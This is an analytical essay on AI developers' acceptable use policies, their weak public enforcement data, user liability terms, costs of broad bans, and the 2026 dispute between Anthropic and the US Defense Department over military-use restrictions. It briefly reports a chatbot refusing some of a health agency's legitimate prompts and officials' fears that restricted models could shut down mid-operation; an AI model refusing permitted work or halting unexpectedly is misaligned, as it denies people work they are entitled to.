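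OpenAI disclosed less about enforcement in 2025 than in 2024, when it received credit for describing its classifiers, reviewers and bans in the GPT-4 system card. The system card for o3, the model that Wan and colleagues assessed in 2025, contained much less about enforcement. One example it gave was that the model could refuse to use an image generator if a prompt might violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may have enforced its rules just as actively as before, but outsiders had less information to check whether it did.

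### The companies' own figures

Some companies publish their own enforcement data. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned for violating its usage policy and how many appeals it has processed, along with figures on its reports of child sexual abuse material and on requests from law enforcement. In March and August 2025, Anthropic released longer reports on attempts to misuse Claude, how it detected them and how it responded. OpenAI published a similar report in May 2024 on covert influence operations that had used its models.

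These publications are good evidence that both companies enforce at least some of their rules, but they are much less useful for judging how well. The number of banned accounts could rise because more people are breaking the rules, because the service has more users or because the company has become better at catching violations. To separate these explanations, outsiders would at least need to know how much people use the models, and Wan and colleagues found that no company published detailed usage figures for its flagship model.

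Mistakes are also hard to identify, because the number of appeals shows only how often users objected to a decision. Finding out how often the company agreed that it had been wrong would require the outcomes of those appeals. Reports on individual cases include only misuse that the company detected and chose to describe.

Other companies disclose even less. In the 2025 index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven questions about monitoring after release, including one about whether they disclosed incidents of misuse. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This may help them recognize the same abusers, but it doesn't by itself inform the public about enforcement.

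Klyman proposes collecting data without waiting for companies to publish it, by asking users to donate chat logs or surveying them about their experiences. Researchers could then test, for example, whether companies enforce their rules less strictly on API customers than on chatbot users. This would be a good way to find mistaken refusals and bans, which the people affected have a reason to report, but a much worse way to find successful misuse, because few people would volunteer evidence that they had broken the rules.

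## Whether these policies work as a way to govern AI

Klyman objects to more than the weak enforcement of acceptable use policies. He argues that companies write them alone, that the policies put responsibility on people who can't fulfill it, that strict enforcement would block some good uses, and that differences between policies may make misuse easier. He still thinks governments should build on these policies.

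### Who decides what is acceptable

Developers write their policies without input from users or outside partners. Klyman points out that a corporate customer may be able to negotiate looser terms, while an individual must accept the standard ones. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found a similar imbalance in the terms of 86 generative AI tools. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time.

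Klyman believes companies choose their rules largely to reduce their legal, political and reputational risks. He also expects them to enforce the rules unevenly. Social media companies regularly face accusations of applying their content rules more harshly to Muslims, people of color and dissidents. Marginalized groups also have fewer resources to persuade a company that their content is acceptable. He has no comparable data on AI developers.

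Some developers have asked the public for its views. In one project, researchers surveyed Americans about how language models should behave and used the answers to fine-tune an Anthropic model. Klyman considers such efforts insufficient because no democratic process chose these companies to decide what AI may produce, and a few large firms dominate the market. The survey also influenced only the model's behavior, not the acceptable use policy that sets the rules for its users.

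Klyman sees open-weight models without use restrictions as another way to widen participation in setting use policies, since each company that builds on such a model can choose its own. But this only spreads the decision among more companies.

Klyman is right that companies have the final say over their published rules. Their motives are harder to establish because a ban on fraud or child sexual abuse material protects both the company and the public.

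### Responsibility placed on users

Meta's Llama licenses require users to indemnify Meta, which means protecting it against third-party claims over how those users use the model. Klyman argues that developers use such terms, and acceptable use policies generally, to avoid responsibility for the effects of models they chose to build and release.

Klyman's main example is self-harm. It is reasonable to hold people responsible if they deliberately spread material that encourages it. But someone who is thinking of harming themselves and asks a chatbot for help may break the same rule just by describing how they feel. Suspending that person's account would not make them safer. Developers can monitor conversations for signs of danger, but he warns that this increases surveillance and could expose private information if the company protects its data poorly.

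Newer evidence supports Klyman's description of the terms. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from November 2025. Two people checked each service's terms against 59 questions, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle disagreements.

All six services made users solely responsible for keeping both their prompts and the model's answers within the rules. Users were also liable if a third party complained. No provider accepted liability for the answers or gave users guidance on how to control them, yet every provider could suspend or terminate the service over a violation.

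Holding users responsible is much harder to justify for answers than for prompts. Users can't fully control an answer, because it depends partly on how the company trained the model and on instructions the company adds to the user's request. Pandit and colleagues cite the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce child sexual abuse material, after which the social network X repeated that only users were responsible for outputs. People who ask for such images are responsible for doing so, but the company also decides what its model can produce.

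The terms don't settle who would be liable in court. Pandit and colleagues argue that some terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, in which case they would not bind consumers. Newman and Sawicki found that virtually all the terms they studied required users to compensate the provider in some circumstances, such as when users broke a promise not to infringe copyright. Their study covers copyright and legal disputes, not banned uses, so it supports Klyman's wider point about shifting risk but doesn't test his claim about acceptable use policies.

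### The costs of strict enforcement

Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited using the model for activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including the operation of "heavy machinery". Klyman imagines a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn transcripts of spoken instructions into robot commands. The policy didn't define heavy machinery, and the model would be helping to operate a machine, so Meta could plausibly claim that the company had violated the policy.

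The claim would be stronger for a large factory robot than for a small one that could hardly injure anyone. But a cautious company might avoid Llama 2 in both cases rather than pay a lawyer to interpret the clause. Such a clause can therefore burden companies even if Meta never enforces it, mainly those most willing to follow the rules.

Klyman's other examples concern people whom the bans could harm:

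- **Drug users.** Five developers restricted content about illegal drugs in some way. Broad restrictions could affect social services that help people use drugs more safely, as well as criminals who sell them.
- **Sex workers.** Bans on sexual content could stop sex workers from using a chatbot to answer clients, which might reduce the harassment they face. They also could not make consensual intimate images of themselves. Klyman suggests that non-consensual images might then dominate the market for their likenesses, which is the most speculative of his examples.

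These cases show how a broad rule could do harm, but Klyman doesn't document a company enforcing its policy in this way. Court records from 2026 describe a similar problem that occurred in 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to enable uses appropriate to the agency's work. A small charity with the same problem would probably find it harder to get a developer's attention.

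Klyman wants developers to weigh the costs and benefits of each ban. He suspects that many don't, because they copy policies from other organizations.

Strict enforcement can also discourage safety research. To find out whether a model will help with something dangerous, researchers often have to ask it to. This may break the developer's policy, and they may lose their accounts. Klyman cites work by Longpre and colleagues, who found in 2024 that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from their rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise not to ban or sue people who test a model in good faith.

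The letter's request is reasonable, although companies would need some way to recognize people who falsely claim to be researchers. OpenAI's current ban on training competing models has a research exception, but it applies only to that ban, so it is much narrower than the protection the letter asked for.

### Whether inconsistent policies enable misuse

Klyman describes three ways that differences between policies could lead to misuse. First, people who want to misuse a model could exploit gaps in enforcement by deployers, which have to apply many policies at once. Hugging Face and GitHub have had difficulties that give this argument some support, but those difficulties concern the sites' own policies. Klyman doesn't show that misuse is more common on platforms whose models have different rules.

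Klyman also expects inconsistent policies to lead people who use several models to misuse them by accident. These people may well not know each model's rules, but inconsistency is probably not the main reason. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to a site's terms. If so few people read the terms, making the policies more alike would do little to prevent accidental misuse.

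The third argument is that models may be less likely to refuse uses that few developers ban. Henderson and Lemley's finding on professional advice fits this, but it doesn't show that a lack of shared rules was the cause. A better test would compare how often models refuse requests that many developers ban with how often they refuse similarly dangerous requests that few ban.

Klyman asks developers to agree on the main unacceptable uses and to make their policies compatible where they can, though he doesn't want every policy to be identical. Compatible definitions would be useful to cloud providers even if they had no effect on misuse.

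### The case for building on the policies

Klyman also sees value in the policies, partly because even an unenforced license can deter cautious companies. Developers sometimes act against other companies. OpenAI reportedly suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, under its rule against developing competing models. That case suggests that a company's terms can have consequences, although the rule protected OpenAI's business rather than the public.

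The policies have also helped establish norms among developers. In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that organizations publish usage guidelines prohibiting material harm, such as spam and fraud. OpenAI's policy was among the first, and many other developers of closed models adopted similar language. By 2024, the companies' rules went further than the voluntary codes of the G7, Canada and the United States, none of which recommended binding restrictions on risky uses.

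Governments have taken different approaches to these policies:

| Rules | What they ask of developers | Do they require enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclose any acceptable use policy to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the model | No |
| China's interim measures (2023) and safety guidance (2024) | Act against illegal use and prohibit 31 listed risks | Yes, for illegal use |
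| US voluntary commitments (2023) | Publicly report appropriate and inappropriate uses | No |

Klyman cited the EU's disclosure requirements from draft Annexes IXa and IXb, which became Annexes XI and XII in the final law. Disclosure helps regulators and other companies learn the rules, but it doesn't improve the rules. China's approach is much stronger, and Klyman writes that it has had some success in making developers censor their models. The risks China lists include false information and "subverting state power", so the same legal tools can shield the government from criticism as well as protect the public from harm.

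Klyman advises policymakers to consider the restrictions companies already have, reinforce them and help close gaps in enforcement. For example, every developer in his sample banned unlawful uses, and governments could encourage developers to enforce that ban in specific ways.

The advice that governments reinforce companies' policies is good for conduct that is already illegal, because a legislature has decided that it should be. It is less convincing for lawful uses such as political campaigning. If companies lack the legitimacy to restrict these uses alone, a government would not solve the problem by simply reinforcing their choices. It would first have to decide, through its own lawmaking, which restrictions the public should adopt.

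### Military use as a test

Developers can change their rules on military use without anyone else's agreement. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line banning "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Klyman describes the change as a way to make partnerships with militaries easier.

In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep restrictions that the US Department of Defense wanted it to remove. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial policy and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI-controlled weapons could kill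 without human control.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see the department's prompts.

In fall 2025, the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to lift its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic lifted most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

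On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

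Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions. One of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, wrote that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

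Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that the company could not access or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the department could choose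 another supplier.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to designate the company after it refused to allow the two uses, and rejected its claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. That warning applies more to restrictions built into a model than to a contract clause, which can't stop a model from working.

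The case is still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

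The dispute supports Klyman's view that institutions take these terms seriously even when the developer can't enforce them. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, so the department could have accepted the two restrictions and ignored them, but it fought to remove them. The case also confirms his warning about private agreements, because the public policy didn't show that Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

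Klyman's account of companies' motives fits this case less well. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A company concerned only with limiting its legal and commercial risk would probably have given in, although Anthropic may also have valued its reputation for safety.

But keeping the restrictions didn't give Anthropic control over what the military does with AI. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department at about the time the government cut ties with Anthropic. Even a complete victory in court would only protect Anthropic from unlawful punishment. It wouldn't oblige the department to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

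Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is close to Klyman's argument that nobody chose these companies to set the rules. However, a standard of "all lawful uses" protects people only as far as the law does, and Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance has not kept up. Congress could settle the question by deciding which uses to prohibit, and Henderson and Lemley prefer that kind of solution to private terms. Such a law would bind the department no matter which company supplied the model.
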